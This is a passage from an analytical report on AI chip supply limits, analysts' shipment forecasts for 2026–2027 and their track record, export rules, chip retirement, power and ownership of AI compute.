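| CoWoS | 130,000 wafers a month | end of 2026 | press reports |
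| CoWoS | at least 200,000 a month | 2027 | market talk |
| CoWoS | 260,000 a month | end of 2028 | press reports |
| Intel EMIB-T | equal to 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month | 2027 | analysts' estimate |
| Intel EMIB-T | equal to 40,000–45,000 a month | 2028 | analysts' estimate |

Packaging capacity would thus double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, while the new 3-nanometre factories will contribute little before 2028. Wei would not predict when supply will catch up. He said in October that the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

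HBM has no comparable list of dates. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027 and reported that customers had offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. According to The Decoder, HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity as standard memory, and the next generation, HBM4, will need nearly four times as much. This limits how much HBM manufacturers can gain by converting ordinary memory lines.

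Chip designers can also raise the memory limit by using less memory per chip. A September report by the research firm DIGITIMES, summarised in 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2,500萬顆 ASIC 出貨首超 GPU*, mentions industry talk that Nvidia may offer its Rubin Ultra GPU with different amounts of HBM to reduce the average per chip. In the 2025 example, cutting a B300's memory from 288 to 192 gigabytes would raise the memory limit from 7.5 million to 11.3 million chips, but packaging would then limit output to 10.1 million.

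DIGITIMES expects the main shortages of 2027 to include parts that the three-step model omits. Each package sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board with insulating layers of a material called ABF. The substrate's core contains woven glass cloth. Large packages need special grades of this cloth, such as T-glass, that expand very little when heated, because otherwise the substrate warps and connections break. DIGITIMES lists T-glass, other low-expansion glass cloth, high-end ABF substrates and many-layered circuit boards alongside HBM. In November, TrendForce said that supplies of CoWoS, HBM and substrates were tight and that slow assembly of server racks was limiting shipments, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：明年AI ASIC出貨動能超越 GPU AI伺服器看增三成*.

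Without capacity figures for glass cloth or substrates, a forecaster can't calculate how many chips those materials allow, so the limit from wafers, packaging and HBM could be too high. But the model also omits chips made outside TSMC's supply chain. DIGITIMES expects the Chinese foundry SMIC and Chinese packaging firms to account for about 14 per cent of high-end accelerators in 2027.

### Lithography and growth to 2031

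Over a longer period, manufacturers can expand the supply of packaging, memory and glass cloth, but all advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These print the finest circuit patterns onto wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine can process a limited number of wafers a day, and both TSMC and memory makers need these machines.

The Europe 2031 scenario, which starts from Dean's forecast, projects that these machines will be the main cause of a slowdown in the growth of global AI compute. Growth falls from 3.4 times a year historically to 2.2 times today and a projected 1.25 times by 2031. The scenario measures total compute in gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which rises from about 30 at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031.

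The scenario checks this total against the capacity of EUV machines, assuming the world will have around 700 of them by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 gigawatts. If half their capacity went to AI, the total would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the projection.

The calculation shows that EUV machines could support the projected growth, but not that they would limit growth to that level. About 340 of the 370 gigawatts would be new and would use only 39 to 44 per cent of the machines' capacity. With a 70 per cent share of that capacity, AI could add 550 to 610 gigawatts. AI's expected 86 per cent share of 3-nanometre wafers in 2027 suggests that its share of EUV capacity could also rise above half, although the machines serve many other products. In the scenario, packaging and HBM would keep output below the EUV maximum,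 so the slowdown depends on them too.

TSMC is more optimistic. On a call in July, it said it plans capacity with its equipment suppliers well in advance and foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. An analyst on the call noted that ASML had just announced an increase in EUV capacity for 2028, so the estimate of 700 machines may be too low. TSMC raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and analysts expect it to invest $75–90 billion in 2027. It also plans to use High-NA EUV, a newer type of machine that prints finer patterns, from 2030.

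However, TSMC's answer covers only its own plans. Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC builds for less than the sum of those forecasts. It could therefore have enough machines for its plans and still make too few chips to meet demand. The case for some slowdown is strong, because AI can't keep raising its share of advanced wafers once it uses most of them, but the exact rate of 1.25 is much less certain.

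The 1.25 growth figure also means different things in the two forecasts. In Dean's, it is the growth in the number of chips made each year, and with speed per area still improving by 1.35, the compute made each year would grow about 1.7-fold. In Europe 2031, it is the growth in the total stock, measured in gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, and Dean's table has the power needed per H100e falling from 750 watts in 2025 to 550 in 2027, a gain of about 1.17 times a year. If that continued, 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts would mean nearly 1.5-fold growth in H100e.

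### Chips that need neither HBM nor the newest processes

Many FPGAs and neuromorphic chips avoid these shortages because they use older processes and don't need EUV machines, CoWoS packaging or HBM. Factories for older processes also have spare capacity. TSMC said in July that demand for these processes was "not that strong" outside a few areas such as power-management chips and image sensors.

The FPGAs that avoid every supply limit are mostly small and slow. Among the faster models, AMD's V80 card uses HBM, and the newest designs from Altera and Intel need EUV lithography. Large FPGAs also need high-end substrates, which DIGITIMES expects to run short.

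Orders limit the output of FPGAs and neuromorphic chips long before factory capacity does, so spare capacity would not make either a large source of compute. A few dozen wafers a year would be enough for all the neuromorphic chips in known machines. Forecasters therefore have to estimate demand for these chips instead of factory capacity.

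## Analysts' shipment forecasts and their record

Several research firms forecast AI hardware shipments a few times a year, using factory capacity and what suppliers and customers tell them about orders. According to 聯合新聞網, the Taiwanese firm DIGITIMES forecast in September 2026 that makers would ship 25.95 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027, including 15.26 million ASICs. In November, DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecast that global AI server shipments would reach 4.65 million in 2027, with Google TPU servers making up more than 40% and overtaking NVIDIA's.

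TrendForce published growth rates without totals. In early November it expected AI server shipments to grow 36 per cent in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027科技產業大預測／全球AI server出貨量年增36% 增幅優於2026年*. By December it had cut this to nearly 30 per cent, 聯合新聞網 reports. 聯合新聞網's *AI 伺服器 2027需求續強 法人估全球出貨量年增24%* cites unnamed investment analysts who forecast 24 per cent growth that year.

| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
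|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | high-end accelerators | 15.8 million | 25.95 million | 64.5% |
| DIGITIMES | AI servers | over 2.5 million | 4.65 million | up to 86% |
| Unnamed analysts | AI servers, by tray | 3.1 million | 5.5 million | 77% |
| Unnamed analysts | Nvidia racks | 80,000 | 101,000 | 26% |
| TrendForce, early November | AI servers | not given | not given | 36% |
| TrendForce, December | AI servers | not given | not given | nearly 30% |

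### Chips, trays, servers and racks

An Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs contains 18 trays of four GPUs each. A customer who wants 72 GPUs can buy one such rack or nine ordinary servers with eight GPUs each. If customers switch from servers to racks, an analyst who treats each tray as a server will report twice as many servers for the same number of chips. An analyst who counts racks will report almost 90 per cent fewer systems.

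DIGITIMES expected these racks to make up 42 per cent of the 2.37 million high-end AI servers shipped in 2026, or about a million units, according to 聯合新聞網's *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵*. It must be counting each tray as a server, because a million racks would hold 72 million GPUs, several times the world's output. A million trays would hold 4 million GPUs and fill about 55,000 racks. The unnamed analysts expected 80,000 racks that year, about 45 per cent more.

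Counting servers instead of accelerators also adds about 20 percentage points to DIGITIMES' growth forecast for 2027, because it expects the average server to hold about 5.6 accelerators, down from 6.3. Much of the drop comes from TPU servers, which DIGITIMES expects to make up over 40 per cent of the 2027 server total. That is at least 1.86 million servers for 8 million TPUs, or about four chips each.

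TrendForce's figures point the other way, with chips growing faster than servers. In December it expected GPU shipments to grow by about 30 per cent in 2027, and the ASICs of four big North American cloud companies by 85 per cent. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) had put GPUs in 69.7 per cent of AI servers and ASICs in 27.8 per cent. Weighting the growth rates by these shares gives:

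0.697 × 30% + 0.278 × 85% = 45%

The result is rough because the weights are shares of servers, not chips. TrendForce also expects slower growth, of at least 66 per cent, for the ASICs of the big Chinese cloud companies. But even if all ASICs grew by 66 per cent, the total would rise by 39 per cent, well above TrendForce's forecast of 30 per cent for servers. TrendForce may be counting many slower-growing servers with mid-range chips, or it may expect each server to hold more chips.

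ASICs also have more weight in DIGITIMES' figures, where they make up 46 per cent of the accelerators shipped in 2026. Applying TrendForce's growth rates to that mix gives 55 per cent. The gap between the two firms can then be split into three steps:

| Calculation | Growth in 2027 | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce's servers | 30% | |
| TrendForce's chips | 45% | 15 points |
| TrendForce's growth rates with DIGITIMES' mix | 55% | 10 points |
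| DIGITIMES' accelerators | 65% | 10 points |

Only the last 10 points come from different forecasts of shipment growth. They are the net result of two disagreements that partly cancel, since DIGITIMES expects ASIC shipments to grow by 111 per cent and GPU shipments by only 25 per cent.

TrendForce is unusual in giving FPGAs a separate share. ServerNews' *TrendForce* reports that the firm put them in 3.2 per cent of AI servers in 2025 and expected 2.5 per cent in 2026. With total shipments growing by 28 per cent, the number of FPGA servers would barely change.

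### How the forecast for 2027 changed in a year

In December 2025, DIGITIMES forecast shipments of over 10 million ASICs and 11.77 million GPUs in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *ASIC晶片出貨量挑戰千萬顆！估後年威脅GPU*. DIGITIMES has since revised the forecast twice. Some totals in the table are calculated from its growth rates and shares.

| Date of forecast | ASICs in 2026 | ASICs in 2027 | GPUs in 2027 | Total in 2027 |
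|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 8.33 million | over 10 million | 11.77 million | over 21.8 million |
| September 2026 | 7.24 million | 15.26 million | 10.69 million | 25.95 million |
| 1 December 2026 | not given | about 15.8 million | about 10.2 million | about 26 million |

Between the first two dates, the ASIC forecast for 2027 rose by about half, while the forecast for 2026 fell by 13 per cent. One explanation is that shortages delayed about a million ASICs from 2026 to 2027. DIGITIMES reported that TPUs were in particularly short supply in 2026. The combined forecast for the two years rose from over 18.3 million ASICs to 22.5 million, an increase of at most 23 per cent.

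A change of scope could also explain the lower figure for 2026, and the published numbers are consistent with either explanation. The first forecast covered ASICs and GPUs for data centres, while the second covered "high-end" accelerators. DIGITIMES defines high-end servers as those with HBM, so the second forecast may leave out chips that the first included. If so, the forecast for high-end ASICs in 2027 rose by more than half.

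DIGITIMES also uses a much wider category, "data center AI chips", which includes server CPUs, networking chips and mid-range GPUs. DIGITIMES Asia's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* (2025) gives 30.5 million of these chips for 2024, about four times the number of AI accelerators sold that year, and forecasts 53.4 million for 2030. The 2030 figure is therefore not comparable with the 26 million accelerators forecast for 2027.

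On 1 December 2026 DIGITIMES cut its forecast for Nvidia by 500,000 GPUs, to about 8.6 million. 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* reports that DIGITIMES also raised its September forecast for Amazon from 2.55 million chips to over 3 million, which offset most of the cut, so the total hardly changed. The article also gives sales of 5 million to 6 million in a passage on AMD's racks. These can't all be GPUs, because DIGITIMES' total allows for only about 1.6 million GPUs from makers other than Nvidia. The figure probably refers to AMD's Venice server CPUs.

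### The export rules of November 2026

DIGITIMES attributed the Nvidia cut partly to new US export rules, which took effect on 19 November, and partly to large customers using more of their own chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. They also need one for data centres anywhere that provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

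National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives that limit as 12 million TPP (speed times bit length), and an H100 has about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 760 H100s

About 200 to 300 B300s, or three to four racks, would also reach the limit, so the rules affect far more than the largest data centres.

Sales to customers in China were only 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but DIGITIMES estimated that Chinese demand accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre business, counting smuggled chips, Chinese-owned data centres abroad and rented computing power. The same share of the 9.1 million GPUs in its September forecast would be 1.4 million to 2.3 million. DIGITIMES cut only 500,000 GPUs from the forecast because demand exceeds supply, so Nvidia can sell most of the affected chips to other customers. DIGITIMES expected delayed and cancelled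 orders to start having an effect in the first quarter of 2027.

NOWnews' *黃仁勳才卸任！輝達宣布停止對中國出貨H200晶片 川普去年才放行* reports that Nvidia has also stopped shipping the Hopper GPUs it had licences to sell in China. These GPUs brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 GPUs a quarter, or 320,000 to 384,000 a year. If DIGITIMES' September forecast included sales at this rate, losing them could explain most of the cut.

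TrendForce lowered its growth forecast for the whole market from 36 to 30 per cent, which means about 4 per cent fewer AI servers in 2027. It cited the export rules, possible delays to data centres after the US midterm elections, mismatched component supplies and delays to new chips. It also expected the rules to push Chinese cloud companies towards domestic chips. Those chips will have to come from Chinese foundries with limited capacity, so a forecaster who lowers an estimate of Nvidia's sales can't assume that the same number of Chinese chips will replace them.

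### When ASICs pass GPUs

DIGITIMES says that ASIC shipments will pass GPU shipments for the first time in 2027. Other firms have given different dates. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) expected it to happen by 2026, but TrendForce's January forecast for that year had two and a half times as many servers with GPUs as with ASICs. The earlier statement may have meant growth rates. Counterpoint Research (2025) chose 2028, when it expected ASIC shipments to exceed 15 million. (The press release is dated January 2025, but it mentions Marvell's purchase of Celestial AI, which Marvell announced in December 2025, so the year is probably a misprint for 2026.)

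Counterpoint and DIGITIMES were closer at the time than their dates suggest. Counterpoint expected ASIC shipments to triple between 2024 and 2027, and gave Google 64 per cent of the 2024 total. With Epoch AI's estimate of 2.19 million TPUs for 2024:

2.19 million ÷ 0.64 × 3 = 10.3 million ASICs in 2027

This is close to the "over 10 million" that DIGITIMES forecast in December 2025, so the two firms' dates differ mainly because DIGITIMES later revised its forecast. The firms also count different chips. Counterpoint assigns the whole 2024 market to Google and Amazon, so it leaves out Huawei. DIGITIMES must be counting Huawei's 2.1 million chips as ASICs, because they wouldn't fit in its GPU total. Without them, its 2027 forecast is 13.2 million ASICs, still well ahead of GPUs.

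Epoch AI counts 4.9 million GPUs from Nvidia and AMD in 2025 and 5.0 million ASICs from Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, so the two classes were already about level. The difference is much smaller than the likely error in the Nvidia count alone. DIGITIMES' figures for 2026 are 8.5 million GPUs and 7.2 million ASICs. If both sources are right, GPUs pull ahead in 2026 and ASICs overtake them in 2027, so no single year marks a lasting change.

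GPUs have a larger lead in compute, because the average ASIC sold in 2025 was only about 42 per cent as fast as the average GPU. For ASICs to supply more compute than GPUs in 2027, that ratio has to exceed:

10.69 million GPUs ÷ 15.26 million ASICs = 70%

ASICs would come close even without faster chips, because Google's share is growing and its TPUs are faster than most other ASICs. The table applies the speeds of leading 2025 chips to DIGITIMES' September forecast for 2027. The speed for the remaining ASICs, which come from Microsoft, Meta and several Chinese companies, is an assumption.

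| Group | Units in 2027 | H100e per chip | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 10.69 million | 2.5 (B300) | 26.7 million H100e |
| Google | 8.01 million | 2.33 (TPU v7) | 18.7 million H100e |
| Amazon | 2.55 million | 0.67 (Trainium2) | 1.7 million H100e |
| Huawei | 2.10 million | 0.77 (Ascend 910C) | 1.6 million H100e |
| Other ASICs | 2.60 million | 0.77 (assumed) | 2.0 million H100e |

ASICs would supply 24.0 million H100e, or 47 per cent of the total. But most of the chips sold in 2027 will be newer than the B300. DIGITIMES expects only 3.8 per cent of accelerators, about a million chips, to use the B300's 4-nanometre process, so at least 8.1 million of Nvidia's 9.1 million GPUs should be Rubins.

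Dean projected in 2025 that a Rubin would provide six H100e. If that was right and the other GPUs are as fast as a B300, GPUs will supply about 55 million H100e. If ASICs from makers other than Google average one H100e each, a TPU would have to provide six H100e, 2.6 times as much as a TPU v7, for ASICs to match GPUs. Such a jump is possible, as the v7 was about five times as fast as its predecessor, the v5p. ASICs could therefore pass GPUs in compute too, but only if Google's new chips are much faster than the v7.

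These unit forecasts also imply more compute than the packaging plans do. The GPUs would provide 55 million H100e, and adding the ASICs at 2025 speeds brings the total to 79 million. That is close to the 78 million from extending the trend, but the calculation from packaging capacity gave only 58 million. At least one of the inputs must be wrong, and Dean's figure for Rubin's speed is an obvious candidate.

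GPUs seem likely to stay ahead for longer in revenue. In December 2025, DIGITIMES Asia forecast that packaging revenue from data-centre GPUs would be over 40 per cent higher than from ASICs in 2030, but it has since raised its ASIC numbers.

### Scoring older forecasts

Dividing the outcome by the forecast gives a simple score. A ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too low.

In 2018 the research firm Tractica forecast a $66.3 billion market for deep-learning chips in 2025 (*Deep Learning Chipset Market to Reach $66.3 Billion by 2025*). It expected more than three-quarters of this to come from phones, cars, cameras and other "edge" devices, leaving less than $16.6 billion for data centres. TechInsights put the 2025 data-centre market at $220 billion.

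Omdia's 2024 forecast covered only AI chips for the cloud and data centres. UKTIN's *Omdia* reports that Omdia expected that market to grow from $78 billion in 2024 to $151 billion in 2029, with growth slowing sharply from 2026.

| Forecast | Made in | Forecast value | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractica, all deep-learning chips in 2025 | 2018 | $66.3 billion | $220 billion, without edge devices | at least 3.3 |
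| Tractica, data-centre share in 2025 | 2018 | under $16.6 billion | $220 billion | over 13 |
| Omdia, data-centre AI chips in 2029 | 2024 | $151 billion | $220 billion in 2025 | 1.5 so far |
| DIGITIMES, accelerators in 2025 | July 2025 | over 10 million | 9.9 million | just under 1 |
| TrendForce, AI servers in 2026 | October 2025 | over 20% growth | 32% growth, provisional | at most 1.10 |

TechInsights includes AI CPUs, so its wider scope could explain some of the largest ratios. Nvidia's compute revenue is a narrower check. Epoch AI lists $111 billion for the first three quarters of Nvidia's fiscal 2026, and the fourth quarter added about $51 billion. The total, $162 billion, is 2.4 times Tractica's forecast for the whole market and almost ten times its data-centre forecast.

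Tractica was wrong about the mix of chip types as well as the total. It expected ASICs to earn the most revenue in 2025, followed by GPUs. If Nvidia earned $162 billion of the $220 billion data-centre market, at most $58 billion was left for data-centre ASICs. For ASICs to match Nvidia's revenue, edge ASICs would have had to earn over $100 billion, which is more than Tractica expected from all deep-learning chips.

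Tractica would have been unlikely to notice this error from a unit forecast. Its *Deep Learning Chipset Shipments to Increase to 2.9 Billion Units Annually* (2019) raised the market forecast for 2025 to $72.6 billion, or about $25 for each of the 2.9 billion chips. Data-centre accelerators accounted for only about 10 million chips in 2025, so even a large error in their number would barely have changed the total.

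Deloitte's *semiconductor industry outlook* describes an even larger gap between revenue and volume for 2026. Deloitte expects generative AI chips to bring in nearly $500 billion, about half of all chip revenue, from fewer than 20 million units. It puts those units at roughly 0.2 per cent of all chips sold, but 20 million out of 1.05 trillion chips is about 0.002 per cent.

Omdia's error was partly about timing. It expected demand for AI applications to replace the first wave of adoption as the source of growth in 2026, and thought smaller, more efficient models would hold back spending. Instead, Nvidia's compute revenue rose from about $51 billion in the quarter ending in January 2026 to about $86 billion in the quarter ending in October. Omdia was right that Google's TPUs would become more important.

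Omdia's forecast looks too low even after allowing for a difference in scope. Its $78 billion for 2024 was only about three-quarters of Nvidia's compute revenue in the year to January 2025, perhaps because Omdia left out boards and servers. But three-quarters of what Nvidia earned from February to October 2026 is more than $151 billion. The forecast is for 2029, so it could still come true, but only if the market shrank.

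TechInsights' forecast may now be too low. In January 2026 the firm expected the market to exceed $500 billion by 2028, a year earlier than it had previously forecast. Steady growth from $220 billion in 2025 to $500 billion in 2028 would put the market at about $290 billion in 2026. Nvidia's compute revenue alone was about $268 billion in the four quarters to October.

Short-range forecasts were more accurate. DIGITIMES forecast over 10 million high-end accelerators for 2025, and Epoch AI's sales figures show 9.9 million. But DIGITIMES published its forecast in July, when half the year was over, and Epoch AI leaves out several smaller makers. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2026 growth in AI server shipments from over 20 per cent in October 2025 to 28 per cent in January and nearly 31 per cent in August, as 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce 2026年 AI 伺服器出貨成長從28%上調至近31%* reports. It raised the forecast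 again in October 2026, to 32.2 per cent. Together, these revisions add at most 10 per cent to expected shipments, but this compares TrendForce's forecast only with its own later estimates, so it would not reveal an error in how TrendForce counts servers.

Of the forecasts covered earlier, Deloitte's minimum for GPUs in 2018 remains unconfirmed, and the AI 2027 forecast for 2025 was a fifth too low. Estimates of past shipments can be just as inaccurate, as Epoch AI's first count of Trainium2s was.

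### What a few forecasts can show

This is a small, non-random sample of forecasts. Research firms sell their full reports and publish the headline numbers, so the forecasts that outsiders can find tend to be those the firms chose to promote. Tractica's and Omdia's forecasts also missed for the same reason, which is that both firms underestimated how much companies would spend on large AI models, so they shouldn't count as two independent tests.

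The record shows that a forecast seven years ahead can be wrong by a factor of three in the total and by a factor of more than ten in one part of it. We can't infer the average error from this record, or conclude that forecasts will continue to be too low. Nearly all of these forecasts have been tested only during a boom, and one made just before a slump would probably be too high.

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI servers by 28 per cent for 2028 and 40 per cent for 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *SemiAnalysis下修全球AI伺服器資本支出 台、美供應鏈同步受衝擊*. If the new forecast is right, spending in 2030 will be 0.6 times what SemiAnalysis previously forecast. The cuts also change the expected mix of chip classes. Nvidia accounts for 66 per cent of the reduction in silicon, while SemiAnalysis left its forecasts for Amazon's Trainium chips in 2027 and 2028 unchanged because Amazon has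 enough data-centre projects under way.

### Why the forecasts miss

Analysts often use cloud companies' spending plans to forecast demand, but those plans can change faster than shipments. In January 2026 TrendForce expected capital spending by the five largest North American cloud companies to rise by 40 per cent that year. By October it expected a rise of 106 per cent for nine companies, including these five. Over the same period its forecast for growth in AI servers rose by only about 4 percentage points.

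Higher prices explain part of the difference. 聯合新聞網's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%* reports that TrendForce raised its spending forecast for 2027 because of dearer servers, dearer components and suppliers' demands for advance payment. It expected AI server revenue to grow from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, with 36 per cent more servers:

(920 ÷ 479) ÷ 1.36 = 1.41

The average server would therefore cost 41 per cent more. Memory is one reason. DIGITIMES's *Tech Forum 2025* put the price of HBM4 about 53 per cent above that of its predecessor, HBM3E. A forecaster who converted spending into servers at constant prices would predict far too many servers.

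Double ordering can also mislead anyone who relies on order books. Suppose a cloud company needs 100,000 GPUs but expects to receive only half of what it orders, so it orders 200,000. An analyst who adds up orders will count 100,000 GPUs that nobody needs. When supply improves, the company cancels the extra orders and demand seems to collapse, although the company's needs haven't changed. Advance payments should make order books more reliable because they make extra orders more expensive, but they also mean that buyers spend the money before the chips ship.

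Chipmakers have their own reasons to be optimistic, since a high target can attract customers and investors. Intel aimed for $500 million in revenue from its Gaudi AI chips in 2024, but its chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, admitted in October that the company would fall short. He blamed the move from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that was hard to use. Intel could have made more chips, so a forecast based only on factory capacity would not have accounted for these problems.

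Chipmakers' own forecasts can also be too low. TrendForce reports that MediaTek doubled its forecast for 2026 AI ASIC revenue to $2 billion. Counterpoint had said in January that MediaTek's high-volume production was about a year late. A forecaster might have correctly expected a delay and still underestimated how much MediaTek would sell once production began.

A target can also describe a market rather than a company's sales. According to Deloitte, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has put the total market for data-centre AI accelerators at $1 trillion by 2030. AMD could miss its own sales targets even if her forecast is right.

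Outsiders often can't tell which of these problems caused an error, because most research firms don't publish their models. Counterpoint says it combines wafer use and factory capacity with cloud spending and growth in AI applications, but its press release doesn't give the inputs. If DIGITIMES and Counterpoint relied on the same estimate of TSMC's packaging capacity, their agreement on about 10 million ASICs for 2027 would be much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts. Epoch AI publishes its code and price ranges for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so anyone can change a price and see how the chip estimate changes.

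## From chips shipped to compute available to AI systems

A count of chips sold is an upper limit on the compute that AI developers can use. Some of the chips have been retired and others are waiting for a data centre. Most of the rest do other work, and chips in use rarely reach their rated speed. For a single developer:

compute in use = (chips sold − chips retired) × share in operation × developer's share × utilisation

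Rough figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with chips in millions of H100e, are:

(20.4 − 0.3) × 0.8 × 0.11 × 0.4 = 0.7 million H100e

On these figures, OpenAI got about 3.5 per cent of the rated speed of all the AI chips sold since 2022. The retirement figure is small under any reasonable assumption, but the utilisation figure is close to a guess.

### Old chips

Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. Few have reached that age, because makers used to sell far fewer chips. In 2022 Nvidia sold about 770,000 data-centre GPUs, mostly A100s worth about 0.3 H100e each. If all of them had left service by the end of 2025, the world's stock would have shrunk by about 270,000 H100e, or 1.3 per cent.

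If sales grow by the same factor every year, cumulative sales grow by that factor too, and the retired share depends only on growth and lifespan:

retired share of all compute ever sold = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor ^ lifespan in years)

| Lifespan | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Sales grow 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6% | 20% |
| 4 years | 3% | 12% |
| 6 years | 0.4% | 4% |

The first growth rate is the trend since 2024, and the second is roughly what Dean's forecast implies after 2027. Forecasters can ignore chip retirement during a boom, but they need to account for it soon after the boom ends.

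Owners may retire chips long before the chips fail. Goedecke cites failure data from Titan, an older American supercomputer. In its best-cooled section, over 95 per cent of GPUs survived three years, and from 60 per cent to 90 per cent or more survived six, depending on their position. Newer GPUs run hotter and may fail sooner. Chips tend to leave frontier training before they are retired. For the five newest designs it studied, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use in frontier training. Owners can still use these chips for inference if the output is worth the cost of the electricity.

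### Delivered but not yet running

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers. The assembler then has to build and ship the servers, and the buyer has to install them. CoreWeave, a large cloud company that rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was describing it in weeks.

Even a short delay between sale and operation matters when sales grow this fast. Makers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, more than a fifth of all H100e sold by the end of that year. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a delay of half a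 quarter to two quarters. It estimates that 69 per cent of Google's compute (90 per cent interval: 55 to 88 per cent) and 74 per cent of Meta's was running at the end of 2025.

Using a single average delay for all chips can give a misleading estimate of how many are running. Suppose the stock of shipped chips triples every year, and two-thirds of chips start running a year after shipping while the rest start immediately. A forecaster who applies the typical one-year delay to every chip will conclude that a third of the stock is running. The true share is 56 per cent, because a third of the chips shipped in the past year are also running.

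Delays can also affect a whole generation of chips. Many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 racks reportedly waited months in early 2025 because the racks overheated. Epoch AI argues that a lasting bottleneck would eventually reduce chip sales, since few companies would keep buying hardware they can't switch on. Strong sales are therefore evidence that installation has roughly kept up, although buyers may stockpile chips for a while to keep their place in the queue.

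### Power

In January 2026, Epoch AI gave a figure of 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e, which is about 670 watts each, or roughly 1,340 watts including the rest of the data centre.

The power needed per unit of compute varies widely between chip models. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, gives IT power, which includes servers and networks but not cooling.

| Chip | IT power per chip | IT power per H100e |
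|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 930 W | 2,900 W |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,450 W | 1,450 W |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 870 W | 1,330 W |
| Nvidia B300 (in a 72-GPU rack) | 2,220 W | 880 W |
| Nvidia B200 (in a 72-GPU rack) | 2,090 W | 830 W |

CoreWeave's accounts support the H100 figure. In 2024, when nearly all its new GPUs were H100s and H200s, the company added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU.

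An owner who replaces A100s with B300s gets more than three times as much compute from the same amount of power. A power shortage could therefore lead owners to retire working chips early, which would remove more compute than the age-based calculation suggests.

If makers sell 31 million H100e in 2026, as the trend suggests, those chips will need about 27 gigawatts of IT power, assuming they use as much power per H100e as the B300. Assuming cooling and power conversion add a fifth, the total is about 33 gigawatts, compared with about 27 gigawatts for everything sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the draw of all AI compute at "tens of gigawatts" in July, comparable to that of New York state.

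Better chips reduce the need for power, but not by enough. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the compute leading systems deliver per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. If annual chip sales grow 2.5-fold in compute, the power that builders add each year has to grow by:

2.5 ÷ 1.34 = 1.9 times

If builders managed only 1.5 times, they could install twice as much new compute as the year before, and the remaining chips would have to wait. Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint on the largest systems. If their trend continued, the leading system would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, about the output of nine nuclear reactors, though developers could spread a training run over several sites.

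Prices suggest that operational compute was scarce in 2026. By You's account, the rental price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 per cent by May. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, Google will pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the typical price for long contracts in August 2025. High demand and a lack of power could explain these prices equally well, so we can't use them to work out how many chips were waiting for electricity.

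### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, and Meta had about 2.3 million.

Ownership of custom chips is easy to estimate because Google and Amazon kept theirs. For Nvidia's GPUs, Epoch AI takes the company's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and uses analysts' estimates to divide that half between them. It attributes 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, and about 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google in 2025. Large buyers pay perhaps 5 to 10 per cent less than others, so their chip counts are 3 to 6 per cent higher than an estimate based on revenue share alone.

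Epoch AI also checks the shares against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. The analysts' estimate of 11 per cent for Meta would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's spending fell in 2025, during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

### Who uses them

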